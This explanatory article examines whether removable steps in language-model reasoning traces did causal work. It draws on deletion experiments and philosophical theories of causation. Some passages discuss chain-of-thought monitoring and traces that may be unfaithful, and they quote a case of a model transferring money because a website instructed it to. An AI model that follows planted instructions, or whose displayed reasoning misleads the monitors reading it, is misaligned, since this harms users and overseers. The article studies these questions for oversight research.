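# Whether a removable reasoning step did any work

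## Reasoning traces and steps that can be taken out

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are early examples. The working, called a reasoning trace, can run from a few sentences to many thousands of words. Researchers have found that they can delete almost any single sentence or short passage from a trace, leave the rest in place, and still get the same answer. The deleted text may still have helped produce the original answer, because something else may have done the same work once it was removed.

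### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, including its own earlier output, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Models produce reasoning traces, which researchers call chains of thought, in the same way. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a simple demonstration. A model that has to give the result of a calculation immediately often gets it wrong. If the user also asks for the reasoning, the model writes "Let's break down the problem step by step", then the steps, and its accuracy improves significantly.

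Developers usually train models to write reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as shaping the trace only through its contribution to a rewarded final answer, without grading the trace directly.

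Writing out intermediate results helps because nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers. The size of the stack limits how many operations the network can carry out in sequence for any one token. A result from a high layer can get back to the low layers only if the model writes it as a token and then takes that token in as input. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent operations must pass through it. The network can complete a short series by internal computation, which happens in its activations (the numbers computed inside its layers), so a reader of the trace won't see it.

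Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) point out in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that each step can use only the prompt and the steps before it. An early step can therefore affect everything the model writes after it.

### Deleting a step and forcing an answer

Steps are not marked in a reasoning trace, so the experimenter has to choose where to split it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", then joins any piece shorter than twelve words to the piece before it. Under this rule, the correct traces of the paper's four models average between 21 and 62 steps on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) splits at the end of every sentence or paragraph. A step is therefore a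 sentence or short passage whose boundaries depend on the experimenter's rule. Steps also vary widely in content. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists eight types, including restating the problem, planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt and checking an earlier result.

To delete a step, the experimenter cuts it from a finished trace and gives the model the question and the rest of the trace. The model must then answer without writing any more reasoning, because it could otherwise rewrite the missing step. This constraint is called forced answering. Zhai and colleagues impose it by adding the marker that ends the model's thinking phase and a short request for the final answer. Nikankin and colleagues add the opening of a sentence, "So the answer is", for the model to complete, and they sample five completions because one correct completion might be luck. The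 step is removable if the outcome stays the same.

Zhai and colleagues deleted steps one at a time from four models' correct solutions to mathematics problems. More than 90% of each model's steps were removable.

A model can need its reasoning trace even when most of the individual steps can be removed. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model failed at least four times out of five when forced to answer without a trace, so the trace as a whole was plainly needed. When they cumulatively removed steps from the part of the trace that leads up to the answer, they could cut it to between 18% and 31% of its steps, on average, before the answer suffered.

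### What engineers and overseers make of it

Removable steps are a potential saving for people who pay for computation. *Free()* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models produce 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for a single problem, and describes the excess as overthinking, with dead ends, repeated calculations and too much checking. The remedies include limiting length, pruning unimportant tokens and setting rules for stopping early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step and found that it often jumps to a stable, high value in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that a cruder method, stripping mathematical traces of all natural language and putting their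 lines in random order, still led to 83% accuracy.

None of this work on shortening traces needs to establish whether a removed step contributed to the original answer, because the saving is real as long as the answer stays the same. But calling a step wasteful can imply that it contributed nothing, even if no one has tested that. Zhai and colleagues explain long traces with a mathematical model in which checking is, by definition, an "idle" move that contributes nothing. *Step-GRPO* (2026) also aims to shorten traces, but its labelling instructions count checking as valid and useful, and reserve the label "redundant" for repetition and stalling.

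Whether a reasoning step did any work matters more to people who read traces for oversight. Korbak and colleagues use "monitor" to mean an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of harmful intent. They report that when models misbehave, their traces often contain plain descriptions of what they are doing, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Part of their case for monitoring is that on hard enough tasks the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, so some of the reasoning has to appear in it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same argument.

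Removable steps seem to weaken that case. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), many tokens in a trace may be explanation the model adds after its answer is fixed. Korbak and colleagues themselves suggest that if altering a trace rarely changes the output, the trace may be "confabulated or performative". Nikankin and colleagues go further and treat steps that look significant but turn out to be removable as a form of unfaithfulness, because the displayed reasoning does not match how the model reached its answer. Whether they are right depends on why the steps could be removed, which a single deletion does not show.

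Suppose an experimenter deletes the sentence about the website and the model still transfers the money. An engineer can drop the sentence, but an overseer still needs to know whether it influenced the original transfer. The website's instruction is still in the prompt and may be enough to produce the transfer by itself. The sentence may have been only commentary, or it may have influenced the original transfer, with the instruction producing the same result once the sentence was gone. Even if it was only commentary, it could be true, and a monitor would have been right to raise an alarm over it. Liu and colleagues therefore measure efficiency and faithfulness separately. A trace can be faithful but wasteful if the model really follows a detour, and a short trace can still leave out something the answer depended on.

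### An example: 17 × 24

Suppose a model is asked to compute 17 × 24 and writes three steps before answering 408.

- Step A: 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the product is 340 + 68 = 408.
- Step B: as a check, 17 × 25 is 425, and 425 − 17 = 408.
- Step C: the result looks reasonable.

An experimenter now deletes steps and forces an answer each time.

| Deleted | Left in the trace | Is 408 still written there? |
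|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | Yes, in B |
| B | A and C | Yes, in A |
| C | A and B | Yes, in both |
| A and B | C | No |

Each step is removable, so a test that deletes one step at a time gives the same result for all three, even though A and B each contain a complete derivation of the answer and C contains no arithmetic.

Some published methods would handle this short trace oddly. Zhai and colleagues' cutting rule would make step C part of B, because C is too short to stand alone. Nikankin and colleagues would exclude the trace altogether. They first remove every step that suffices for the answer by itself, because the model could simply copy the answer from it. Here that leaves only C, which supports nothing. The precaution is sensible, but it means their figures come from traces from which they had already removed duplicates of this kind.

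If the model still answers 408 after a deletion, there are four explanations to consider.

- The step was idle, meaning that it made no causal contribution to the outcome. Step C is the natural candidate.
- Another written step does the same work. With A gone, the model can take 408 from B.
- The model writes the step again. Forced answering leaves no room for this, but in experiments that let the model go on writing from the gap, it may just multiply 17 by 24 a second time.
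- Internal computation takes the step's place. The network may be able to produce 408 from the question alone.

How plausible it is that a model computed a product internally depends on the size of the numbers. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that a transformer trained to write products directly did well on numbers of one or two digits, such as 17 × 24, and very poorly on large ones. Scale alone has not removed this limit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that no model it tested without extended reasoning scored above 60% on multiplication, and that scores improved only when models could write a large number of reasoning tokens. It is therefore reasonable to suggest that a model computed 17 × 24 internally, but the same claim about a product of two five-digit numbers would need a good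 deal of evidence.

A step is redundant if, in its absence, another step, a rewritten version of it or internal computation would have done its work. A redundant step is different from an idle one, and may well have produced the answer. More than one substitute can be available at once. For example, if A is deleted, the model might take 408 from B even though it could have computed the number unaided.

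Measurements of a step's effect can easily mislead, as step B shows. Once the model has written A, the probability of the answer 408 is presumably close to its final value, and B barely changes it. Scalena and colleagues call steps that leave the answer's probability unchanged "epiphenomenal", a term from philosophy for something that accompanies a process without affecting it. But if A is deleted, B is the only place in the trace where the answer appears. The model had also already written 408 in A when it wrote the last figure of the check in B. It may have calculated that figure by subtracting 17 from 425, or it may have copied it from A. If it copied the figure, deleting A does not fully remove A's influence, because part of it survives in the text of B.

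### Two different questions

Whether the model could have reached its answer without a step is a different question from whether the step helped produce that answer, though calling a step "unnecessary" can blur the two. If the answer stays the same when a step is deleted, the model could have done without that step, at least for that trace and that way of forcing an answer. The model could therefore have reached 408 with any one of A, B or C removed. Whether a step helped in the original run depends on what happened in that run, and the three steps can differ in this respect. A probably helped, if the model relied on the trace at all, C probably did not, and B may or may not have.

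Zhai and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when discussing their measure of redundancy. They write that whether the model generated a step "in vain" is a separate question from whether it still needs the step to reach the correct answer, and that their measure covers only the second.

Philosophers of causation have long had names for cases where a step contributes to an answer that the model would have reached without it. If the model used both A and B and either would have sufficed, the case is called overdetermination. If it used only A, but B would have sufficed, the case is called preemption. In both cases, the model still answers 408 when A is deleted.

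## Overdetermination, backup causes and causes that do nothing

Deleting a reasoning step tests whether the answer would have been different without it. Philosophers have tried to define causation by the same comparison, and have had the most trouble with cases where something else would have produced the effect anyway.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of this kind in *Causation* (1973). Given two distinct events c and e that both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened had c not happened. To test this, we imagine a situation as close as possible to the real one but without c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that this normally means keeping the past the same until just before c, then letting events unfold.

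If e depends on c, then c is a cause of e. On Lewis's definition, c is also a cause of e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e (d depends on c, and e depends on d), even if e would have happened without c.

A chain of dependence can distinguish the actual cause from the backup in many cases. Suppose two assassins, a woman and a man, take aim at a dictator. The woman fires and kills the dictator. The man sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, though he would have shot if she had not. The death does not depend on her taking aim, because the man would have killed the dictator if she hadn't. But the death does depend on her bullet in mid-flight, because by then the man has given up, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. So a chain links her to the death, and no such chain starts from him. In cases like this, known as early preemption, the backup process stops before the actual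 one has finished.

Ned Hall's example of Suzy and Billy shows that Lewis's 1973 definition of causation fails. Both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. This is late preemption, in which the backup process is still under way when the effect happens, and the effect cuts it off. Suzy's throw plainly broke the bottle, yet the bottle would have shattered without it. There is also no chain of dependence linking her throw to the shattering. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle even if Suzy's had vanished in mid-flight, so the shattering does not depend on any event between her throw and the impact. Lewis's definition therefore implies that her throw was not a cause.

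In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) discusses a further kind of preemption called trumping, which he credits to Jonathan Schaffer. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. Either order alone would have been enough. But the soldiers obey the major whenever orders conflict, so Lewis judges that they advance because of the major's order. For all anyone knows, nothing interrupted the process leading from the sergeant's order to the advance.

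In simultaneous overdetermination, nothing favours one cause over the other. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it. Lewis thought it unclear whether to call each throw a cause or neither, and set such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. But he ruled out calling only one of the throws a cause.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

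Another approach looks for sets of conditions that were enough to bring about the effect. In an example from J. L. Mackie (1965), a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit could not have burned the house down without flammable material nearby, and something else could have started a fire, but the short circuit was a necessary part of one sufficient set of conditions. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) developed a similar idea into the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held.

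The NESS test works well when two rocks hit a bottle at the same time. Suzy's throw and the bottle's position are together enough for the bottle to shatter, but the bottle's position alone is not. The same is true of Billy's throw, so both throws count as causes.

Late preemption is harder. Lewis objected in 1973 that analyses of this type tend to confuse causes with preempted backups, such as Billy's throw. If Billy throws accurately, nobody catches his rock and nobody moves the bottle, then the bottle must be broken by the time his rock has passed, because only an earlier shattering could stop the rock from breaking it. His throw is a necessary part of that set of conditions, so it passes the test. A defender can reply that every stage of the process from throw to shattering must actually have taken place, and Billy's rock never hit the bottle. This reply gives the right answer, but it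 depends on whose rock hit, which the facts about who threw do not settle.

Unequal contributions cause a different problem. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Dyrkolbotn argues that the NESS test does not count Jane as a cause, because any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which is enough without Jane's. Jane would count if the set included only the weaker fact that Julie gave at least half a dose. The verdict then depends on how one describes Julie's act, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether Jane helped to kill Bob.

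### Influence instead of dependence

Lewis made two further attempts to explain late preemption. In the 1980s he compared the actual process with one that had no backup. If Billy had stayed at home, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, and her rock would have followed the same path. Lewis argued that if her throw is a cause in that case, it must also be a cause in the actual one, since the process is the same. Someone who removes the other reasoning steps and finds that one step still yields the answer might likewise infer that this step caused the answer when all the steps were present.

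Lewis abandoned the idea in 2000 because of the soldiers example. The sergeant's order would have made them advance if the major had been silent, and the process leading from that order to their advance may be the same when the major shouts too. The comparison would therefore make the sergeant's order a cause, which Lewis thought was wrong.

His replacement was influence. Event c influences event e if a range of small changes to when and how c happens would change whether, when or how e happens. A cause is anything connected to the effect by a chain of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock or thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have had no effect.

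Critics have raised several objections to this account. Billy does have some influence, because his rock would have arrived first if he had thrown early enough. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, but he does not say how large is too large. The account also counts too many things as causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, then the victim's dinner influences the time and manner of his death, but few people would say that dinner killed him. Lewis answered that real and spurious causes differ in degree. *Trumping the causal influence account of causation* (2009) uses a variant of his own soldiers example against him. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's cases of a person who chooses freely while a hidden device stands ready to force the same choice.

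### Dependence and production

In "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004), Hall concluded that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in Lewis's sense, and the other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another.

Production and dependence can each occur without the other. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If both rocks hit at the same time, each throw produces the shattering and neither is needed. If Billy is absent and a friend stops someone from grabbing Suzy's arm before she throws, the shattering depends on the friend, even though the friend did nothing to the bottle.

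A reasoning trace can contain both production and dependence. A step that works out 408 can produce the answer. A step such as "careful, that is 24, not 42" supplies no part of the calculation, but the answer may depend on it because it prevents a mistake. Deleting a step tests whether the answer depends on it. Testing for production requires following the process from the step to the answer, and Hall's distinction does not provide a way to do that.

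### The Halpern–Pearl definition in equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that describes the process explicitly. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for each that shows how its value depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition to three conditions. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

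1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is some set W of variables (possibly empty) such that, if W is held at the values it actually had, changing X would prevent the outcome.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

X can be one variable or several together. In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where x′ is some other value of X, w is the actual value of W, and φ is the outcome.

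For late preemption the variables are ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws), SH (Suzy's rock hits), BH (Billy's rock hits) and BS (the bottle shatters). Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

So Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit it. Both of them throw.

| Change made | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
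|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we can hold BH at its actual value of 0. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a cause. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw in this way, since Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. His throw is not part of a larger cause either, because Suzy's throw meets the second condition alone and the third condition rules out adding his.

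For simultaneous overdetermination only one equation changes. Billy's rock now hits whether or not Suzy's does:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT
- BS = SH or BH

All five variables are actually 1. If Suzy does not throw, BH stays at 1 and the bottle still shatters. Holding other variables at their actual value of 1 does not prevent this, so her throw is not a cause by itself, and neither is Billy's. If ST and BT both change to 0, the bottle does not shatter. The two throws together are therefore a cause, and each throw is only part of it.

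The earlier versions of the definition counted each throw as a full cause, because they allowed the test to set BT to 0 even though Billy did throw. They needed an extra condition to stop the same move from making Billy's throw a cause in the preemption case. Halpern points out that the modified version distinguishes cases where either factor was enough from cases where both were needed, since each factor is a cause by itself only when both were needed.

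In both sets of equations, the bottle shatters if either child throws and survives if neither does. An experimenter who controlled only the throws and saw only whether the bottle broke could not find out which set was right, no matter how often they repeated the experiment. The sets differ in BH, which records whether the backup reached the bottle.

### Which derivation gave the answer?

The same equations fit the 17 × 24 trace, in which the model works out 408 in step A, reaches 408 again in step B as a check, and remarks in step C that the result looks reasonable. Let A be 1 if step A is in the trace, and B be 1 if step B is. Let RA be 1 if the model uses the 408 from step A when it writes its answer, and RB be 1 if it uses the 408 from step B. For simplicity, suppose the model cannot do the multiplication internally.

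If A preempts B, then RA = A and RB = (B and not RA), and the answer is 408 if RA or RB is 1. If A and B overdetermine the answer, only the equation for RB changes, to RB = B.

| Deleted | If A preempts B | If A and B overdetermine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 408, from A | 408, from A and B |
| A | 408, from B | 408, from B |
| B | 408, from A | 408, from A |
| C | 408, from A | 408, from A and B |
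| A and B | Not 408 | Not 408 |

The answers agree in every row. The source of the model's 408 differs only when both derivations are present, as they were in the original run. Deleting A and B together shows that the model needed at least one of them. It also distinguishes them from C, which the third Halpern–Pearl condition would exclude from any joint cause. But it can't show whether B helped or was only a backup.

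An experimenter who deletes A and keeps the rest of the trace holds the text of B at its actual value. This is like holding Billy's throw fixed, which still lets him break the bottle. To reveal the dependence on A, the experimenter would have to hold RB at 0 by stopping the model from using the 408 in B, which would be legitimate only if RB was 0 in the original run. Telling preemption from overdetermination therefore requires a record of which route the model actually used, and deleting text doesn't provide one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns of a related difficulty inside neural networks, where interventions on components can miss causes that were each sufficient for the same effect.

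Sometimes such a record exists. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. She would still have been rejected if she had been a man, because the bank would have checked her score, or if she had had good credit, because she is a woman. But the bank never checked her credit, so she never failed a credit check. If we hold fixed that she didn't fail one, she would have got the loan as a man. We can therefore say that her sex was the cause, because we know which part of the bank's procedure ran.

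Holding the text of B fixed can also hide a cause. Suppose the model copied the last figure of B from A and would have got the subtraction wrong without it. The answer then depends on A, but deleting A from the finished trace leaves the copied figure in place. Lewis's comparison would let everything after A change as well. An experiment that deletes A and has the model rewrite everything after it comes closer to that comparison.

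The other kinds of preemption have counterparts too.

- **Early preemption.** The model writes only A. Without A it would have written the calculation in B, but with 408 already on the page it never starts.
- **Late preemption.** The software stops the trace once the answer's probability has settled, as in the early-stopping experiments of Scalena and colleagues. Step A settles it, and the stop cuts off B halfway through a calculation that would have reached 408.
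- **Trumping.** The model takes in both complete derivations, but if they disagreed it would follow A.

Lewis's idea of influence suggests testing for trumping by changing the 408 in A to 418, leaving B alone, and seeing which figure the model gives. An answer of 418 would show that the model follows A when the two conflict. It wouldn't quite show that A alone determined the answer in the original trace, where they agreed. The soldiers' rule about rank applies when orders conflict, and one could reasonably say that the soldiers obey both officers when both shout the same order. A model might likewise use both derivations when they match and follow only A when they differ.

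Chance complicates this further, because models usually pick their words by sampling from probabilities. In Lewis's version for chancy events, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. Billy's throw can pass that test because Suzy might miss, so his throw may greatly raise the chance of a shattering. But it does not cause the shattering if her rock gets there first. Similarly, a step that raises the probability of 408 may have been a backup that the model never used.

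Most structural-equation theories assume that outcomes are fully determined. Urbaniak and colleagues relax this assumption by sampling many choices of which variables to hold fixed and averaging the results into a graded score. Their scores matched the standard verdicts in all ten checks on simple cases, including overdetermination and preemption. But the method needs a causal model of the system, so someone still has to supply the equation for RB.

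### What philosophers still dispute

Philosophers have not settled whether each overdetermining factor is itself a cause. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks and both hit, Christopher Hitchcock (2001) and the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count each throw as a cause. Halpern's modified definition counts each throw as only part of a cause, though he allows that calling each one a cause is arguably an advantage of the earlier definitions. Dyrkolbotn prefers to ask whether something made a causal contribution, and by that test both throws did. So did Jane's half dose of poison, which Halpern's modified definition does not count even as part of a cause if Julie had the option of giving none.

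The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "cause". None of these views would let an experimenter count A as a cause but not B if the model used both. A graded measure avoids some of the argument. Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) set a factor's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. Suzy scores 1 if she preempts Billy, because BH is already 0, and ½ if their rocks land together. If a model used ten separate derivations of 408, each sufficient, each would score one tenth. Deleting any one of them would not change the answer, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the ten contributed to it.

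Halpern and Dyrkolbotn disagree about how far the choice of variables may decide what counts as a cause. Halpern describes a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start. With variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are joint causes. If the modeller adds a variable for "the match alone started it" and makes the fire depend on that or the lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause. Halpern defends this result because adding the variable shows what the modeller cares about. Dyrkolbotn wants a stricter rule, "preemption requires proof", under which a possible cause counts as a contributor unless some variable shows that something blocked it. The stricter rule seems right for reasoning traces, because whether the model used B is a fact about the run. An experimenter who has not measured it should not settle it by choosing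 an equation.

Holding backups at their actual values also has critics. Dyrkolbotn objects that it relies on an impossible situation, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws with perfect accuracy but still misses the bottle. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use for overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for switches. In the standard example, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Her choice doesn't seem to cause the train's arrival, but the Halpern–Pearl definition counts it as a cause because, if one holds fixed that the train did not use the left-hand track, it would not have arrived without her choice. Halpern's remedy discounts situations that are less normal than the real one, such as one in which the train takes neither track.

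Reasoning traces contain many switches, such as "Let me split 24 into 20 and 4", which selects one of several methods that all lead to 408. The step explains why the model used that method, and one can accept this without calling the step a cause of the answer being 408.

Checks raise the same issue of normality. In an example Halpern takes from the literature, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and this equation has the same form as the one for two rocks that land together. Under Halpern's modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause, so he has to appeal to normality to exclude it, on the ground that poisoning is abnormal.

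Step B may be an antidote of this kind, a check that would have caught a mistake in A if there had been one. Whether B contributed to the correct answer then depends on how seriously one takes the possibility of a mistake. If the model often makes arithmetic mistakes, a wrong figure in A would not be abnormal, and the case for excluding the check as a cause is much weaker than the case for excluding the antidote.

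## Removing one step at a time and reading an unchanged answer

In 2026 two research teams deleted thousands of reasoning steps one at a time and got opposite results for the DeepSeek-R1 family of models. One team found that almost any single step could be removed without changing the answer, while the other found that removing one step from a mathematics trace changed the answer more than nine times in ten. The teams ran the test differently, and these differences are more important than they first seem.

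### The test and its settings

In a single-step deletion test, a model called the reader answers from a trace with one step removed. The reader can be the model that wrote the trace or a different one. The experimenter can delete each step in turn and report a necessity rate, which is the share of steps whose removal changed the answer.

The necessity rate depends on trace length. If every trace contained exactly one necessary step, the rate would be 20% for five-step traces and 2% for fifty-step traces.

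Some experimenters replace a step instead of deleting it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a step's necessity by putting an alternative step in the same position. Changing a number and deleting it can give different results. Suppose a trace says that 16 eggs minus 3 minus 4 leaves 9, and then that 9 eggs at $2 each bring in $18. If the experimenter deletes the first sentence, the model can still get the 9, or the $18, from the second. If the experimenter changes the first 9 to an 8, the two figures disagree. A new answer would show that the model used the false figure, but not that it had needed the true one. If the answer stays at $18, the model may have ignored the first sentence or detected the mistake.

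Without forced answering, a model reading the edited trace may re-solve the problem and reach the old answer without using the trace. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, deals with this by asking for two answers, one that follows the edited reasoning and one worked out from scratch. The study tests eleven models on 30 problems with four kinds of edit: altered arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In roughly a fifth of trials, the model's own answer did not change, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. The method suits altered numbers better than deletions because a false number, unlike a missing step, leads to a particular wrong answer that the experimenter can look for.

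### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Several of these tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces were short by current standards, with four sentences on average. The team made four kinds of change:

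- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace again from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from it.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

None of these tests deletes a single step while holding the rest of the trace fixed. In the test with mistakes, the model rewrites everything after the altered sentence, so the mistake can spread. In one example, the question gave a figure of 24%, but the altered sentence gave it as 20%. The model used the wrong figure to reach a result of 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%.

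How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On two sets of school science questions and on OpenBookQA, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easier science questions right with no trace, so removing text could hardly make a difference there. On all eight tasks, adding mistakes to the trace changed more answers than cutting text from it. False information may do more harm than missing information, but some of the difference could come from having the model write the remaining text again.

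A trace can change individual answers even when the accuracy score stays the same. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers were more sensitive to cuts in the trace than on any other task except AQuA. The trace must have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

Lanham and colleagues had no separate access to the model's real reasoning process, and they presented each test only as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They did not reword complete traces because, as they explained in a footnote, the model almost always states its final answer in the last steps, so a reader given the whole trace would simply repeat it. Single-step deletion has the same problem, since it leaves those last steps in place unless one of them is the step deleted.

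### Most steps can go, but the answer is still on the page

Zhai and colleagues used both truncation and deletion. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For truncation, they looked for the shortest opening part of each trace that let the model give the correct answer. On average, the models could answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step.

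The search began at one step, so it does not show how often the model needed no trace at all. On easy problems, that may be the main reason steps could be removed. The result also depends on which model reads the trace. When GPT-4o mini read the traces of Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, the removable share fell from 91% to 31%. Qwen3 could evidently get the answer from openings that were much less useful to GPT-4o mini, either because it read its own style of writing better or because it was better at solving the problems.

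For deletion, the team counted a step as critical if the reader no longer gave the correct answer once the step was gone.

| Model | Critical steps on GSM8K | Critical steps on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 | 62 of 743 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 | 3 of 2,604 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 11 of 248 | 7 of 1,416 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 | 8 of 3,744 |

The highest rate is 8.9%, for Qwen3 on GSM8K. The step counts are too small to cover all 1,880 traces. Dividing them by the average trace length gives about 35 to 60 traces for each entry. Three of the four models had lower rates on the harder problems. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to length, since a single step is a smaller part of a longer trace.

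The paper is not quite consistent about which model read the traces in the deletion test. According to its description of the prompts, the test reused the template in which the model reads its own trace. But another passage refers to the answer "the judge produces", and "judge" in this paper often means GPT-4o mini. The description of the prompts is more specific, so the model probably read its own traces. The prompt limited the answer to 64 tokens and stated that one step was missing, which could lead the model to compensate.

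The choice of reader may not matter much for deletion, because another result in the same paper suggests that any competent reader would have passed. Zhai and colleagues gave a reader only the end of each trace. The reader got the correct answer every time from the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace, and at least 96% of the time from the end of a DeepSeek-R1 trace. If the last few steps reveal the answer, a reader can copy it no matter which earlier step is deleted.

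In one of the paper's examples, a problem about number bases, the model needed all 45 steps of its trace, since cutting it off any earlier lost the answer. Each step made a further substitution. Deleting one substitution from the middle would leave the later results in the trace, including the final one. The same trace could therefore be 0% redundant by truncation and almost entirely redundant when each step is deleted on its own.

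This limits what we can infer from the deletion figures. They show that a reader of the finished trace rarely needs any particular step, but deleting an early step does not undo its influence on the closing steps, which the model had already written. A better test would first remove every statement of the final answer, much as Nikankin and colleagues exclude steps that are sufficient on their own.

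### Necessity, sufficiency and three modes

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models through commercial interfaces. The six tasks included GSM8K, judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic and answering medical exam questions. They measured the necessity rate by deleting each sentence in turn. They also showed the model one sentence at a time, and called the share of sentences that brought back the original answer the sufficiency rate. They then shuffled the sentences to see whether order mattered. A six-sentence trace takes 15 queries, and they put the cost at one or two dollars per model and task. The measures come from a framework for judging explanations word by word, described in *ICE* (2026). That paper also sketches an extension that removes random groups of reasoning steps.

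Most of the large models had necessity rates below 17% and sufficiency rates above 60% on sentiment and mathematics. GPT-5.4's rates were 0.1% and 98% on sentiment, and Claude Opus 4.6's were 1.7% and 89% on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative and write that Claude's medical steps are "simply not used".

Their own examples don't support a conclusion that strong. In the medical one, the model reasons through eleven steps to a diagnosis of cholesterol embolization. The question is whether the answer would stay the same without step 3, where the model notes a raised count of a type of white blood cell. But in step 4 the model calls the timing "classic" for that diagnosis, and in step 11 it states the diagnosis and the letter of the answer, so the reader needs only to repeat them.

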